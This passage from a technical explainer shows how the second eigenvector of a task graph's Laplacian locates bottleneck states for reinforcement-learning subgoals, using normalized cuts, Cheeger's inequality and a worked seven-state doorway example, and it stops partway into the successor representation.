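# Finding Bottleneck States in a Task Graph with the Second Eigenvector

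## What is a bottleneck state, and how does a task become a graph?

A bottleneck state is a situation that anyone carrying out a task must pass through to get from one part of it to another. The usual example is a doorway between two rooms. The idea belongs mainly to reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, but psychologists and neuroscientists who study planning are also interested in it. Knowing a task's bottlenecks makes it possible to split the task into shorter pieces, such as reaching the door and then dealing with what lies behind it.

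A person can spot the bottlenecks in a small maze, but not in a task with millions of states. Graph theory offers a method for finding them. Each state becomes a point, and each possible move becomes a line between points. The second eigenvector of a matrix describing this graph gives one number for each state. Where only a few lines connect two regions, the numbers tend to be positive on one side and negative on the other, so the states near the change of sign are candidate bottlenecks. *Identifying Useful Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning by Local Graph Partitioning* (Şimşek, Wolfe and Barto, 2005) applied this technique to the search for subgoals. Shi and Malik had published it five years earlier as a way of dividing images into regions.

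### From task to graph

The standard formal model of a task is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes a state and picks an action, and the environment returns a numerical reward and a next state. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. A policy gives the probability of taking each action in each state. The agent looks for a policy that maximizes the expected sum of future rewards, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps later counts for about a third as much.

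The task graph has one node per state. *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), defines an edge from one state to another wherever at least one action has a positive probability of leading there in a single step. The graph leaves out rewards and the policy.

A matrix W holds the weights of the edges. The simplest choice is a weight of 1 for every edge, but an agent that builds the graph from its own experience has other options. Menache, Mannor and Shimkin (2002) compared three in *Q-Cut*. Raw transition counts give extra weight to edges in the area where the agent wandered early on, when its policy was still random. Equal weights ignore how likely each transition is. They settled on the share of visits to state i that led to state j, which identified bottlenecks best in their experiments. Şimşek and colleagues counted transitions and added the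 two directions together. This makes W symmetric, as the usual eigenvector method requires, but it treats one-way moves as reversible.

A state's degree is the total weight of its edges, and D is the diagonal matrix of these degrees. The volume of a region is the sum of its states' degrees. The transition matrix T gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state under a given policy. If the agent picks edges at random in proportion to their weight, T is D⁻¹W, which is W with each row divided by that state's degree. A different policy on the same task graph has a different T.

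A graph of seven states can illustrate all of this. States 1, 2 and 3 form one triangle, and states 4, 5 and 6 form another. A doorway state d connects to state 3 in the first triangle and state 4 in the second. Every edge has weight 1.

| W | 1 | 2 | 3 | d | 4 | 5 | 6 | degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
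| d | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The degrees sum to a total volume of 16, with 7 in each triangle and 2 at the doorway d. A random walker is equally likely to take any of a state's edges, so from state 3 it steps to 1, 2 or d with probability 1/3 each, and from d it goes left or right with probability 1/2 each. The doorway has two edges, the same as a corner such as state 1, so counting each state's edges cannot identify the bottleneck.

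### Three meanings of "bottleneck"

The literature uses the word for at least three things, which coincide at a narrow doorway and can separate elsewhere.

A bottleneck can be a place where paths converge. Menache and colleagues describe bottlenecks as "accumulation" nodes, where many paths coincide. We can measure this by counting how many pairs of other states have a given state on the shortest route between them. The count is 9 of 15 pairs for d, 8 each for its neighbours 3 and 4, and 0 for the rest. This count is the core of betweenness, which Şimşek and Barto (2008) propose as a generalisation of the bottleneck idea in *Skill characterization based on betweenness*. Paths can also converge without two separate regions. For example, the middle squares of an empty, undivided room lie on many shortest routes.

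A bottleneck state can also mean a state at either end of an edge between two dense regions. Menache and colleagues use this meaning too, calling such states the "border states" of strongly connected areas, and treat the two meanings as the same. Şimşek and colleagues are more exact. They look for two regions such that the agent seldom steps from one to the other, and most of these steps go through a small set of states, which are the subgoals. They call these states "access states", a term from Şimşek and Barto (2004), *Using Relative Novelty to Identify Useful Temporal Abstractions in Reinforcement Learning*, whose examples include an elevator and an airport. An elevator gives access to every floor, but a building may also have stairs, so the paths need not all converge on the elevator. In the seven-state graph, removing the edge 3–d splits off the first triangle and removing d–4 splits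 off the second, and by symmetry neither cut is better. Either way, the ends of the removed edge are the doorway d and a neighbour that is only the last state inside a room.

In the third meaning, used by McGovern and Barto (2001) in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through the Discovery of Useful Subgoals*, a bottleneck is a region the agent tends to visit on successful paths to a goal but not on unsuccessful ones. They measure this with diverse density, a quantity from learning problems where labels apply to bags of examples instead of single examples. Each run through the task is a bag of states, positive if the run succeeded and negative if it failed. In its simplest form, the score of a state s is the product, over all runs, of the probability that s belongs to the run if the run succeeded, or one minus that probability if it failed. Even one successful run that misses s, or one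 failed run that includes it, lowers the score.

Suppose the agent starts at 1 and the goal is 6. Two runs succeed, 1–3–d–4–6 and 1–2–3–d–4–5–6, and one times out after 1–2–3–1–2. Let the probability be 1 if the run contains the state and 0 if it does not. State 3 is on both successes but also on the failure, so it scores 0. State 5 scores 0 because one success skips it. Only d, 4 and the goal score 1. The goal does so trivially, because every success ends there, so McGovern and Barto leave the states around the start and the goal out of the bags. They also accept a state only after its score stays high over many runs, because early in learning there are few bags and the peaks are noisy.

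The total number of visits to a state is a poor indicator of whether it is a bottleneck. In a two-room grid of 21 by 10 squares, McGovern and Barto found that the doorway did not stand out when they counted every visit, because the agent spends most of its time inside the rooms. The doorway was much easier to see when they counted only the first visit in each run.

Unlike the other two definitions, the success-based definition depends on the goal. If the goal moves from 6 to 2, the best runs never visit d, although the graph has not changed. The definition also depends on which routes the agent usually takes. Menache and colleagues describe a maze with two passages, where a cut through the graph identifies both even if the agent uses one of them on most trials. Klissarov and colleagues describe a partial fix by Stolle and Precup, who looked for states that recur in the solutions to a family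 of tasks.

An eigenvector of the task graph contains no information about success, so the definition that suits it combines the first two meanings. A bottleneck state is one that most paths between two well-connected regions must pass through. The regions need not be rooms. McGovern and Barto give the example of a video game in which the player must find a key to open a door, as do Klissarov and colleagues. A state has to record everything that matters for what happens next, so the same square counts as two states, one with the key and one without it. The graph of a room with 50 squares therefore has 100 nodes, in two copies of the room. The only link between the copies is picking up the key, so it connects them as narrowly as a doorway connects two rooms. Şimşek and Barto (2004) also mention building a tool that makes new activities possible, and completing one subtask before the next can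 begin.

### Options, subgoals and the case for bottlenecks

To use a bottleneck, an agent needs a behaviour that takes it there. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) gave the usual form for such a behaviour, the option. An option has three parts: the set of states in which it may start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a rule that gives the probability of stopping in each state. For example, an option for opening a door can start wherever a door is present, its policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and it stops when the door is open. A subgoal is a state that an option is trained to reach, typically with an artificial reward that the agent gives itself for arriving there. In the seven-state graph, an option for d could start in 1, 2 or 3, move from 1 or 2 to 3 and from 3 to d, and stop at d. The agent can then choose this option as if it were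 a single action.

Advocates of bottleneck subgoals make three claims for them, the first being that they help an agent explore. An agent that acts at random tends to stay inside whichever well-connected region it is in. In the seven-state graph, a random walker starting at state 1 takes 18 steps on average to reach state 4, although the shortest route is three steps. The average from the doorway, d, is 9 steps, so an option that goes from state 1 to d in two steps reduces the total to 11. The reduction grows with the size of the rooms.

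Reward information also spreads faster with options. A learning agent estimates the value of each state, meaning the discounted reward it can expect from there, and usually passes these estimates back one step at a time from the place where the reward is. An option lets the agent pass an estimate directly from the state where the option ends to the state where it began. Sutton and colleagues showed this in a grid of four rooms, with two hand-made options per room that led to its two exits. With the goal in a hallway, two sweeps of planning with the options gave correct values to the whole grid, while two sweeps with single moves gave them only to cells within two steps of the goal. With the goal in the middle of a room, where no option ended, the agent needed single moves as well, and the estimates were close to correct everywhere after four sweeps. These results show how much good subgoals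 help an agent that already has them, but they leave out the work of finding them, because Sutton and colleagues supplied the options and accurate models of their effects in advance.

The second effect, the spread of value information, may be the more important. McGovern and Sutton (1998), in *Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, measured the two effects separately in gridworlds and a simulated robot task, using macro-actions, which are closely related to options. Both effects were significant, but the second was larger. This matters particularly for diverse density. As Klissarov and colleagues observe, an agent that must solve the task several times before it can identify a bottleneck has already done the hard exploring, so any gain on that task comes mainly from faster learning.

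The remaining claim is that a subgoal taken from the graph stays valid when the reward moves, because the graph leaves out rewards. Şimşek and Barto wrote in 2004 that getting to the doorway helps "regardless of what the agent needs to do in the other room". This applies only when the goal is in the other room. For an agent in the first triangle, the option for d is as useful if the goal moves from 6 to 5, but if the goal moves to 2, the option leads away from it.

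A badly placed subgoal can slow learning. McGovern and colleagues (1997), in *Roles of Macro-Actions in Accelerating Reinforcement Learning*, concluded that macro-actions can speed up or slow down learning, depending on how well they fit the task. An agent with an unsuitable option keeps going to the wrong place until it learns that nothing is there. Şimşek and Barto (2004) treated accepting a false subgoal as a hundred times worse than missing a true one. Even good options can hold an agent back if it has no other actions. In the four rooms, with the goal in the middle of a room, agents restricted to the hallway options did worse in the long run than those that could also make single moves. Klissarov and colleagues say that, apart from a few results, it is not well understood how aiming for bottlenecks serves larger objectives such as more reward or faster planning.

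### What an eigenvector is

If every state of the graph has a number, multiplying the list of numbers by T replaces each one with the average of its neighbours' numbers. This average is the value a random walker starting at that state would expect to find after one step. Most patterns of numbers change shape when multiplied by T. For example, a pattern with 1 on d and 0 everywhere else becomes one with 0 on d and 1/3 on states 3 and 4. An eigenvector is a pattern whose numbers are all multiplied by the same factor, called the eigenvalue. The pattern with 1 on every state is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1, because the average of ones is one. Another eigenvector has 1 on state 1, −1 on state 2 and 0 elsewhere. After one step, the 1 becomes −1/2 and the −1 becomes 1/2, while state 3 averages 1, −1 and 0 and stays at 0, so the eigenvalue is −1/2. No eigenvalue of T is larger than 1, because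 an average can't exceed the largest number that goes into it. The second eigenvector is the one with the next largest eigenvalue after that of the constant pattern. In the seven-state graph, it is the uneven pattern that random steps take longest to level out.

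## Why does the second eigenvector separate weakly connected regions?

A doorway joins regions of a graph that are only weakly connected, so we can look for one using cuts. A cut divides the states into two sides, A and B, and its weight is the total weight of the edges between them. The most direct method is to find the cut with the smallest weight. Fast algorithms do this exactly, and Wu and Leahy used the method in 1993 to group the pixels of an image.

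The minimum cut, however, often separates a single state from the rest. Suppose a dead end, state 0, is attached to state 1 of the seven-state graph by one edge. Removing the edge 0–1 isolates the dead end, and removing 3–d separates the two triangles. Both cuts remove one edge, so the number of edges cut does not distinguish a doorway from a dead end. Şimşek, Wolfe and Barto noticed the same bias in gridworlds, where the minimum cut may separate one corner square. If the agent can move in four directions, a corner has two edges, so cutting it off removes fewer edges than cutting through a doorway three squares wide.

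The remedy is to weigh the cost of a cut against the size of the pieces it leaves. RatioCut, which Hagen and Kahng proposed in 1992, divides the cost by the number of states on each side and adds the two results. The normalised cut divides by volume instead:

NCut(A, B) = cut(A, B) / vol(A) + cut(A, B) / vol(B)

*Normalized Cuts and Image Segmentation* (Shi and Malik, 2000) introduced this measure to avoid the bias towards small pieces. With the dead end attached, the graph has a total volume of 18. The three cuts of weight 1 compare as follows.

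| Side A | Cost of cut | RatioCut | NCut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.14 | 1.06 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, d | 1 | 0.53 | 0.23 |

Cutting off the dead end gives a high NCut because the dead end's only edge crosses the cut, which makes the first term 1/1. Minimizing RatioCut also rules out this cut here.

NCut also has the advantage of a direct meaning for an agent. Suppose a random walker has wandered around the original seven-state graph for a long time. The graph's eight edges allow 16 moves, counting each direction separately, and in the long run the walker makes each of them equally often. Seven of these moves start in the left triangle and one of the seven leads out, so a walker in the triangle leaves on the next step with probability 1/7. Nine moves start among d, 4, 5 and 6, and one of them leads to state 3, so the probability of crossing in that direction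 is 1/9. The NCut of this split is the sum of the two crossing probabilities, 1/7 + 1/9 = 0.254.

*A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007) gives a general proof of this equality and credits it to Meila and Shi. Their earlier paper, *Learning Segmentation by Random Walks*, treated the edge weights of an image graph as the flow of a random walk and derived the normalised cut from that. Şimşek and colleagues chose NCut over the alternatives because of this random-walk interpretation. If the weights count an agent's own transitions, NCut estimates how likely the agent is to cross from each side to the other under its present policy.

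A low NCut also means both sides hold together well. On each side, the probabilities of crossing and staying add up to 1, so the two staying probabilities sum to 2 minus the NCut, which is 1.746 here. Shi and Malik point out that RatioCut, which they call the average cut, has no such identity, so a split with a low RatioCut may leave a side that is itself loosely connected. In their tests on images, the normalised cut gave better results.

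### From labels to an eigenvector

Finding the split with the lowest NCut is hard. A graph with 7 states has 63 possible splits, and one with 50 states has more than 500 trillion. Shi and Malik include a proof by Papadimitriou that the problem is NP-complete even for graphs laid out on a grid. No known algorithm solves every case of such a problem in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Shi and Malik therefore solve an easier problem whose answer lies close to the one they want.

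We can write a split as a list of numbers, one for each state. Every state on side A gets 1, and every state on side B gets −b, where b = vol(A)/vol(B). For the split at the edge 3–d, side A is the left triangle with volume 7 and side B has volume 9, so b is 7/9. This choice of b makes the numbers sum to zero when each is multiplied by its state's degree. In this example, the sum is 7 − 9 × 7/9 = 0.

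Write y for the list and dᵢ for the degree of state i. The NCut of the split is then a ratio of two sums:

NCut = Σ wᵢⱼ (yᵢ − yⱼ)² / Σ dᵢ yᵢ²

The top sum runs over the edges and the bottom one over the states. An edge inside A or inside B adds nothing to the top, because its two ends have the same number. Each edge that crosses the cut adds its weight times (1 + b)². For the split at 3–d, the top is (16/9)² = 3.16 and the bottom is 7 + 9 × (7/9)² = 12.44, so the ratio is 0.254, as before. In matrix notation, the top is yᵀ(D − W)y and the bottom is yᵀDy. The matrix D − W is the graph Laplacian, and it appears because yᵀ(D − W)y is the weighted sum of squared differences along the edges.

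The problem so far is exact, but it is still hard because each state must have one of two numbers. Shi and Malik let each state take any real number instead, a step called relaxation. They still require the numbers, each multiplied by its state's degree, to add up to zero. Without this condition, the best solution would give every state the same number, which has a ratio of 0 but separates nothing.

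Calculus solves the relaxed problem. At the lowest point, a tiny change to any single yᵢ leaves the ratio unchanged. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

(D − W) y = λ D y

where λ is the value of the ratio. Each solution of this equation is an eigenvector, and its eigenvalue is its own ratio. The smallest eigenvalue is 0 and belongs to the constant list, which the balancing condition rules out. The best remaining list is therefore the eigenvector with the second-smallest eigenvalue, λ₂. Dividing each row of the equation by the state's degree turns it into Ty = (1 − λ)y. The solution is thus the second eigenvector of T.

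If the size of a region is measured by its number of states instead of its volume, the same steps lead from RatioCut to the second eigenvector of D − W, as von Luxburg shows. For the seven-state graph, this eigenvector is nearly the same as that of I − T, but the two can differ more when some states have many more edges than others. A program may also use the symmetric normalised form, I − D^(-1/2) W D^(-1/2), because standard software handles symmetric matrices well. This matrix has the same eigenvalues as I − T, but each entry of its eigenvector is multiplied by the square root of the state's degree, so the program must divide by that square root before ordering the states.

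The relaxed problem still allows every split of the graph, so its lowest ratio, the second eigenvalue λ₂, can't be higher than the lowest NCut. If λ₂ is 0.3, for example, no split has an NCut below 0.3. A large λ₂ can therefore rule out a strong bottleneck without searching through the splits.

### The seven-state example

In the seven-state graph, the second eigenvalue is (9 − √57)/12, about 0.121. The eigenvector is

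| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | d | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0 | −0.76 | −1 | −1 |

We can check these values by averaging neighbours. The average over a state's neighbours should be 1 − 0.121 ≈ 0.88 times the state's own value. State 1 has value 1, and its neighbours' values, 1 and 0.76, average 0.88. State 3 has value 0.76, and its neighbours' values, 1, 1 and 0, average 0.67, which is 0.88 times 0.76. The doorway has value 0, and its neighbours' values, 0.76 and −0.76, average 0.

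Any difference between two neighbours raises the top sum of the ratio, so a pattern with a small ratio changes as little as possible within a triangle, where a change would create differences across many edges. The pattern still has to go from positive to negative somewhere, because the numbers must balance. This change adds least to the top sum where few edges connect the two sides. Here the change from 0.76 to −0.76 takes place over the two edges at the doorway.

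A sweep cut turns the eigenvector into a split by ordering the states by their eigenvector values and computing the NCut at every break in the order. With state 1 alone on one side, the cut crosses 2 edges and the NCut is 2/2 + 2/14 = 1.14. Adding state 2 to that side lowers it to 2/4 + 2/12 = 0.67, and adding the rest of the left triangle lowers it to 0.254. Adding d gives 0.254 again, and the last two splits give 0.67 and 1.14. The sweep tries 6 of the 63 possible splits and finds the two best.

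The eigenvalue, 0.121, is less than half of the best NCut, 0.254, because the eigenvector spreads the change between labels over two edges, 3–d and d–4. A true split makes the whole change across a single edge. The ratio uses squared differences, and the squares of two half-sized steps sum to half the square of one full step.

The relaxation would be exact if the eigenvector had only two values. That happens when every state on side A has the same probability p of crossing in one step and every state on side B has the same probability q. The two-valued list is then an eigenvector with eigenvalue p + q, which equals the NCut. *A Random Walks View of Spectral Segmentation* (2001) describes all the cases in which the algorithm is exact. A narrow doorway is far from meeting this condition, because state 3 steps to d with probability 1/3 and states 1 and 2 never do. The eigenvector still puts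 the states in the right order, which is all the sweep needs.

### Cheeger's inequality

The lower bound leaves open how bad the split from the sweep might be. Cheeger's inequality provides a limit. It uses a close relative of NCut, conductance, which is the cost of a cut divided by the volume of the smaller side only. The conductance of a graph, φ, is the lowest value that any split achieves. As Kwok, Lau and colleagues (2013), in *Improved Cheeger's Inequality*, state it,

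λ₂/2 ≤ φ ≤ √(2λ₂)

Cheeger proved the original version for curved surfaces and spaces, and Alon and Milman extended it to graphs. The left half follows from the relaxation, which makes λ₂ at most the NCut of any split. That NCut is at most twice the split's conductance, because each of its two terms is at most the conductance. The right half is harder to prove. The proof uses a sweep cut and shows that the best split in the sweep also has a conductance of at most √(2λ₂). In the seven-state graph, the lowest conductance is 1/7, or 0.143, which lies between the lower bound of 0.060 and the upper bound of 0.49.

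The inequality therefore means that a small second eigenvalue guarantees a good cut, and vice versa. The square root makes the first guarantee weak. In a ring of 20 states, each joined to two neighbours, λ₂ is 0.049, well below the 0.121 of the graph with the doorway. The best split of the ring cuts two edges and has a conductance of 0.1. The ring has no bottleneck in the sense used here, because all of its states are alike. The eigenvector is a smooth wave around the ring, and the sweep can place the cut anywhere.

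The ring and the doorway differ in their third eigenvalue. In the ring, λ₃ equals λ₂, because a wave shifted by a quarter of a turn varies just as slowly. In the seven-state graph, λ₃ is 0.771, more than six times λ₂. Kwok and colleagues proved that for any k of 2 or more, the sweep finds a conductance of at most a constant times kλ₂/√λₖ. With k = 3 and a large λ₃, this bound grows in proportion to λ₂ rather than to its square root. Their intuition is that a graph with a small λ₂ and a large λ₃ has two well-connected parts joined by a weak link, so the second eigenvector is nearly constant within each part and changes sharply between them. They offer this as a reason why the method works much better on real images than Cheeger's inequality guarantees. This suggests that in a task graph, too, a low λ₂ points to a bottleneck only if λ₃ is much higher.

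Von Luxburg warns that the relaxation is not guaranteed to come within a fixed factor of the best cut, and on some graphs the error grows with the number of states.

### The slowest pattern in a random walk

In terms of the random walker, the second eigenvalue λ₂ is the fraction of the difference between the two sides that is lost through the doorway at each step. If each state's value in the eigenvector is multiplied by its degree, the left triangle's total is 2 + 2 + 3 × 0.758 = 6.27. When every state takes the average of its neighbours, value moves around inside the triangle, but only the edge 3–d can change this total. The loss across that edge is the difference between the values at its ends, 0.758. The triangle therefore loses 0.758/6.27 = 0.121 of its total at each step, which equals λ₂.

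Patterns that vary within a triangle fade much sooner because many edges even them out. The seven eigenvalues of T are 1, 0.879, 0.229, −0.379, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.729. The pattern with eigenvalue 0.879 takes more than five steps to shrink by half. Every other uneven pattern shrinks by at least half within three steps, and those with negative eigenvalues also change sign at each step. After a few steps, most of what remains of any uneven starting pattern is usually the second eigenvector.

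The pattern has value 1 at state 1, so if the walker starts there, the expected value after ten steps is 0.879 to the tenth power, or 0.28. This is still well above 0, so the walker is more likely to be on the left than on the right, although the opposite corner is only four steps away. The doorway d is the only starting state from which, by symmetry, the walker is always equally likely to be on either side, so the expected value from d is 0 at every later time.

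Lecture notes by Lee relate the second-largest eigenvalue to the time a random walk takes to become nearly independent of its starting state. If the transition matrix has no negative eigenvalues, that time is about one divided by the gap between the two largest eigenvalues, up to a factor that depends on the logarithm of the rarest state's long-run frequency. A walk that stays put with probability one half at each step meets this condition. A narrower bottleneck makes the gap smaller, so the walk takes longer to become independent of where it started.

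Shi and Malik also describe the graph as a mechanical system in which each state is a mass and each edge is a spring whose stiffness is the edge's weight. If someone shakes the system, tightly connected states swing together, and the slowest swing moves one region up and the other down. The second eigenvector gives the displacement of each mass in that swing.

### Zero eigenvalues and connected components

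Narrowing the doorway shows how the second eigenvector relates to a basic theorem. Suppose the two edges at d have weight w and all the others keep weight 1.

| Weight w | λ₂ | Value at state 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.121 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | 0.0017 | 0.997 |

As the link weakens, λ₂ shrinks roughly in proportion to w, and the values within each triangle converge. Removing d brings λ₂ to 0. Any vector with one constant on the left triangle and another on the right is then an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0, because no edge joins states with different values.

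The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of connected components, the separate pieces with no path between them. Von Luxburg proves this for all three forms of the Laplacian. For D − W, the proof uses the sum of squared differences, which is zero for any pattern with eigenvalue 0. Such a pattern must have the same value at both ends of every edge, and so the same value throughout each component. The patterns with eigenvalue 0 are therefore exactly those that are constant on each component, and there are as many independent ones as there are components.

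The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of separate components in a graph, but the second eigenvector doesn't count or reliably identify them. If a graph has three separate rooms, the first three eigenvalues are all 0, and software may return any combination of vectors that are constant on each room as the "second" eigenvector, including one that gives two of the rooms the same value. A program should therefore check for separate components with a simple graph traversal before it searches for bottlenecks. The second eigenvector is useful when the graph has one component with a weak link inside it. *Multi-way spectral partitioning and higher-order Cheeger inequalities* (Lee, Oveis Gharan and Trevisan, 2011) describes Cheeger's inequality as an approximate version of the theorem about zero eigenvalues: two eigenvalues close to zero mean that a graph is close to falling into two pieces.

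The Fiedler vector is named after Fiedler, whose *Algebraic connectivity of graphs* (1973) studied the second-smallest eigenvalue of D − W for graphs with edges of weight 1. He called this eigenvalue the algebraic connectivity, and proved that it is zero only if the graph is disconnected and that adding an edge never lowers it. For any graph that lacks at least one possible edge, he also showed that it can't exceed the smallest number of states whose removal disconnects the graph, so it is at most 1 for a graph with a single-state bottleneck. It is 0.268 for the seven-state graph of two triangles joined by a doorway, which is much closer to the 0.198 that Fiedler's formulas give for seven states in a row than to the 7 they give for seven states that all connect to one another.

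Fiedler also worked out where the sign of the eigenvector can change. Kirkland, Rocha and Trevisan (2015), in *Algebraic connectivity of k-connected graphs*, restate his theorem in terms of blocks. A block is a largest possible piece of the graph that stays connected when any one state is deleted, such as one of the triangles or the lone edge 3–d. In a connected graph, either exactly one block contains both positive and negative values, or none does. In the second case, exactly one state with value 0 has neighbors with nonzero values, and deleting that state disconnects the graph.

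The seven-state graph is an example of the second possibility, with its zero at d, and the graph with the dead end is an example of the first. The extra state makes the left side heavier, and the sign changes along the edge 3–d, which is a block of its own. The theorem holds for D − W, and the normalised eigenvector behaves the same way in both graphs. In the graph with the dead end, the normalised values from state 0 to state 6 are 0.94, 0.84, 0.77, 0.55, −0.14, −0.79, −1 and −1, where −0.14 is the doorway's value. The dead end's value is close to its neighbour's, and the sweep cut does not separate them.

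If the block with both signs is a large open room, the sign changes somewhere inside the room, but the theorem doesn't specify where. This limits its use for finding bottlenecks.

### Reading off the bottleneck states

The eigenvector gives one number per state, but an agent needs a list of states to aim for. Several rules can turn these numbers into a list, and they can select different states.

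The simplest way to find the bottleneck is to pick the states with values nearest zero. This picks d in the seven-state graph, but it relies on the two regions having similar volumes. If a room of ten states that all connect to one another replaces the right-hand triangle, with state 4 still beside the doorway, the volumes become 7 on the left, 2 at the doorway and 91 on the right. Because the values multiplied by the degrees must add up to zero, the small room has large values and the big room has small ones. States 1 and 2 have the value 1, state 3 has 0.87 and the doorway has 0.45. State 4 has −0.04, and the other nine states of the big room have −0.09. All ten states of the big room are nearer to zero than the doorway, so this method no longer picks d.

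A sweep cut splits the graph in the right place, between d and state 4, where the NCut is lowest at 1/9 + 1/91 = 0.12. The next lowest is 0.15, between 3 and d. Splitting at zero also works here, since the sign changes between d and 4, but splitting at the median would cut through the middle of the big room. Shi and Malik list zero, the median and the point with the lowest NCut as possible splitting points. They choose the lowest NCut, testing evenly spaced values to find it. Şimşek and colleagues test all N − 1 breaks in a graph of N states, which adds little computation compared with finding the eigenvector.

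After the sweep, Şimşek and colleagues take the states at either end of the edges that cross the cut as candidate bottlenecks. As in the seven-state graph, this rule returns a neighbour along with the doorway. In their gridworld with two rooms, the method returned exactly one subgoal in each of 50 trials, which was the doorway in 34 trials and a square next to it in the other 16. The doorway may have come up more often because, as in the seven-state graph, it is at one end of the cut edge in both of the equally good cuts, while the states on either side of it, 3 and 4 in that graph, are each at an end in only one. An agent that repeats the cut on fresh data and counts how often each state comes up will tend to favour the doorway, d.

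The sweep always returns some split, even in an empty room, so Şimşek and colleagues discard splits with an NCut above 0.05. If every edge has weight 1, two equal regions joined by a single edge pass this test only if each has a volume of at least 40. The two triangles, with an NCut of 0.254, would fail. The threshold therefore also sets how large a region must be before its exit becomes a subgoal.

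Shi and Malik also test whether a cut is stable. When an eigenvector varies smoothly, as it does around the ring, many breaks have similar NCuts and the choice among them is arbitrary. They sort the eigenvector's values into a histogram and divide the smallest count by the largest. This ratio is close to zero when the values form two groups, because the bins between the groups are nearly empty, and high when the values are spread evenly. They don't cut if the ratio is above 0.06. For a task graph, this would be a sensible guard against falsely identifying a doorway in an open space.

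### More than two regions

One eigenvector gives one split, so a building with more than two rooms needs further splits. Shi and Malik's main solution is recursion. They split the graph, compute a new second eigenvector for each part, and split again until the best NCut exceeds a set limit. In a row of four similar rooms, for example, the first split would fall at the middle doorway and the next two at the doorways on either side. Each new eigenvector is computed on a smaller graph.

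The other answer is to use several eigenvectors at once. A program can give each state a position in space, with its values in the first k eigenvectors as coordinates, and group states that lie close together. Von Luxburg shows that the usual version, which groups the points with the k-means clustering algorithm, relaxes the k-way NCut in the same way as the second eigenvector relaxes the two-way one. Shi and Malik show that the third eigenvector is the relaxed solution to subdividing the first two parts, but they found the higher eigenvectors unreliable when used one at a time. The error of the relaxation builds up, and each eigenvector has to be orthogonal to all the earlier ones, whether or not the regions fit that pattern. They recommend computing a new second eigenvector for each part instead.

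Lee and colleagues proved a form of Cheeger's inequality for this case. Take any k groups of states that do not overlap, and for each group work out the chance that a walker inside it leaves on the next step. Let ρ(k) be the smallest value that the worst group's chance can have. Then

λₖ/2 ≤ ρ(k) ≤ C k² √λₖ

for some constant C. In words, a graph has k weakly connected regions if and only if it has k eigenvalues near zero. The seven-state graph has two such eigenvalues, 0 and 0.121, and then jumps to 0.771. The theorem accordingly puts ρ(3) at 0.386 or more. Its true value is 0.5, from the groups {1, 2}, {3, d, 4} and {5, 6}, so a walker in any of the three leaves half of the time. The graph has two regions, and no reasonable way of counting finds a third.

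This supports a common rule for choosing the number of regions, which is to pick the k where λₖ is small and λₖ₊₁ is large. The theory is less helpful when k is large. *Spectral bounds of multi-way Cheeger constants via cyclomatic number* (2024) points out that the factor of k² can make the upper bound trivial, since a probability can't exceed 1. Lee and colleagues found a better bound that replaces λₖ with λ₂ₖ and k² with the square root of log k. For planar graphs, which can be drawn on paper without crossing edges, the logarithmic factor disappears. Many gridworlds and floor plans are planar, though adding a lift or a shortcut between distant rooms can make them non-planar.

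Using several eigenvectors also changes how an agent can identify bottlenecks. In a building with four rooms, the second eigenvector may be nearly constant across a doorway that is easy to see in the third. The agent can group the states first and then take the endpoints of the edges between groups, which finds such doorways without matching each one to an eigenvector. Recursive splitting also finds them, provided that the first split doesn't run through the middle of a room.

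## How does the successor representation contain the same eigenvector?

The method so far needs a graph, so the agent records its transitions, builds W and computes an eigenvector of the Laplacian. The successor representation is another matrix with the same second eigenvector, and an agent can learn this matrix directly from its own moves. Dayan (1993) introduced it in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* for a different purpose. He wanted an agent to apply what it learns about one state to others like it, and argued that two states are alike if similar states follow them. DeepMind's *The hippocampus as a 'predictive map'* gives the example of someone leaving work, whose present state we can describe by what is likely to follow: the commute, picking up the children from school and, later, being at home.

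### Expected discounted visits

The successor representation M has a row for each starting state and a column for each state the agent may visit. The entry M(s, j) is the expected number of visits to j by an agent that starts in s and follows a fixed policy, where a visit t steps ahead counts as γᵗ. The start itself counts as a visit at t = 0. For a random walker in the seven-state graph with γ = 0.9, three of the rows are:

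| Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | d | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.63 | 1.94 | 2.51 | 1.03 | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 1.68 | 1.68 | 3.07 | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| d | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.88 | 2.13 | 1.88 | 1.03 | 1.03 |

Each row sums to 10, apart from rounding, because the walker is in exactly one state at each step and the discounts 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … sum to 10. A walker that starts at state 1 makes 7.08 of its 10 discounted visits in the left triangle and only 1.90 in the right one, so the matrix already reflects the two rooms.

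M follows from the transition matrix T. The entries of T² are the probabilities of getting from one state to another in exactly two steps, those of T³ in three steps, and so on. Adding them up with the discount gives

M = I + γT + γ²T² + γ³T³ + …

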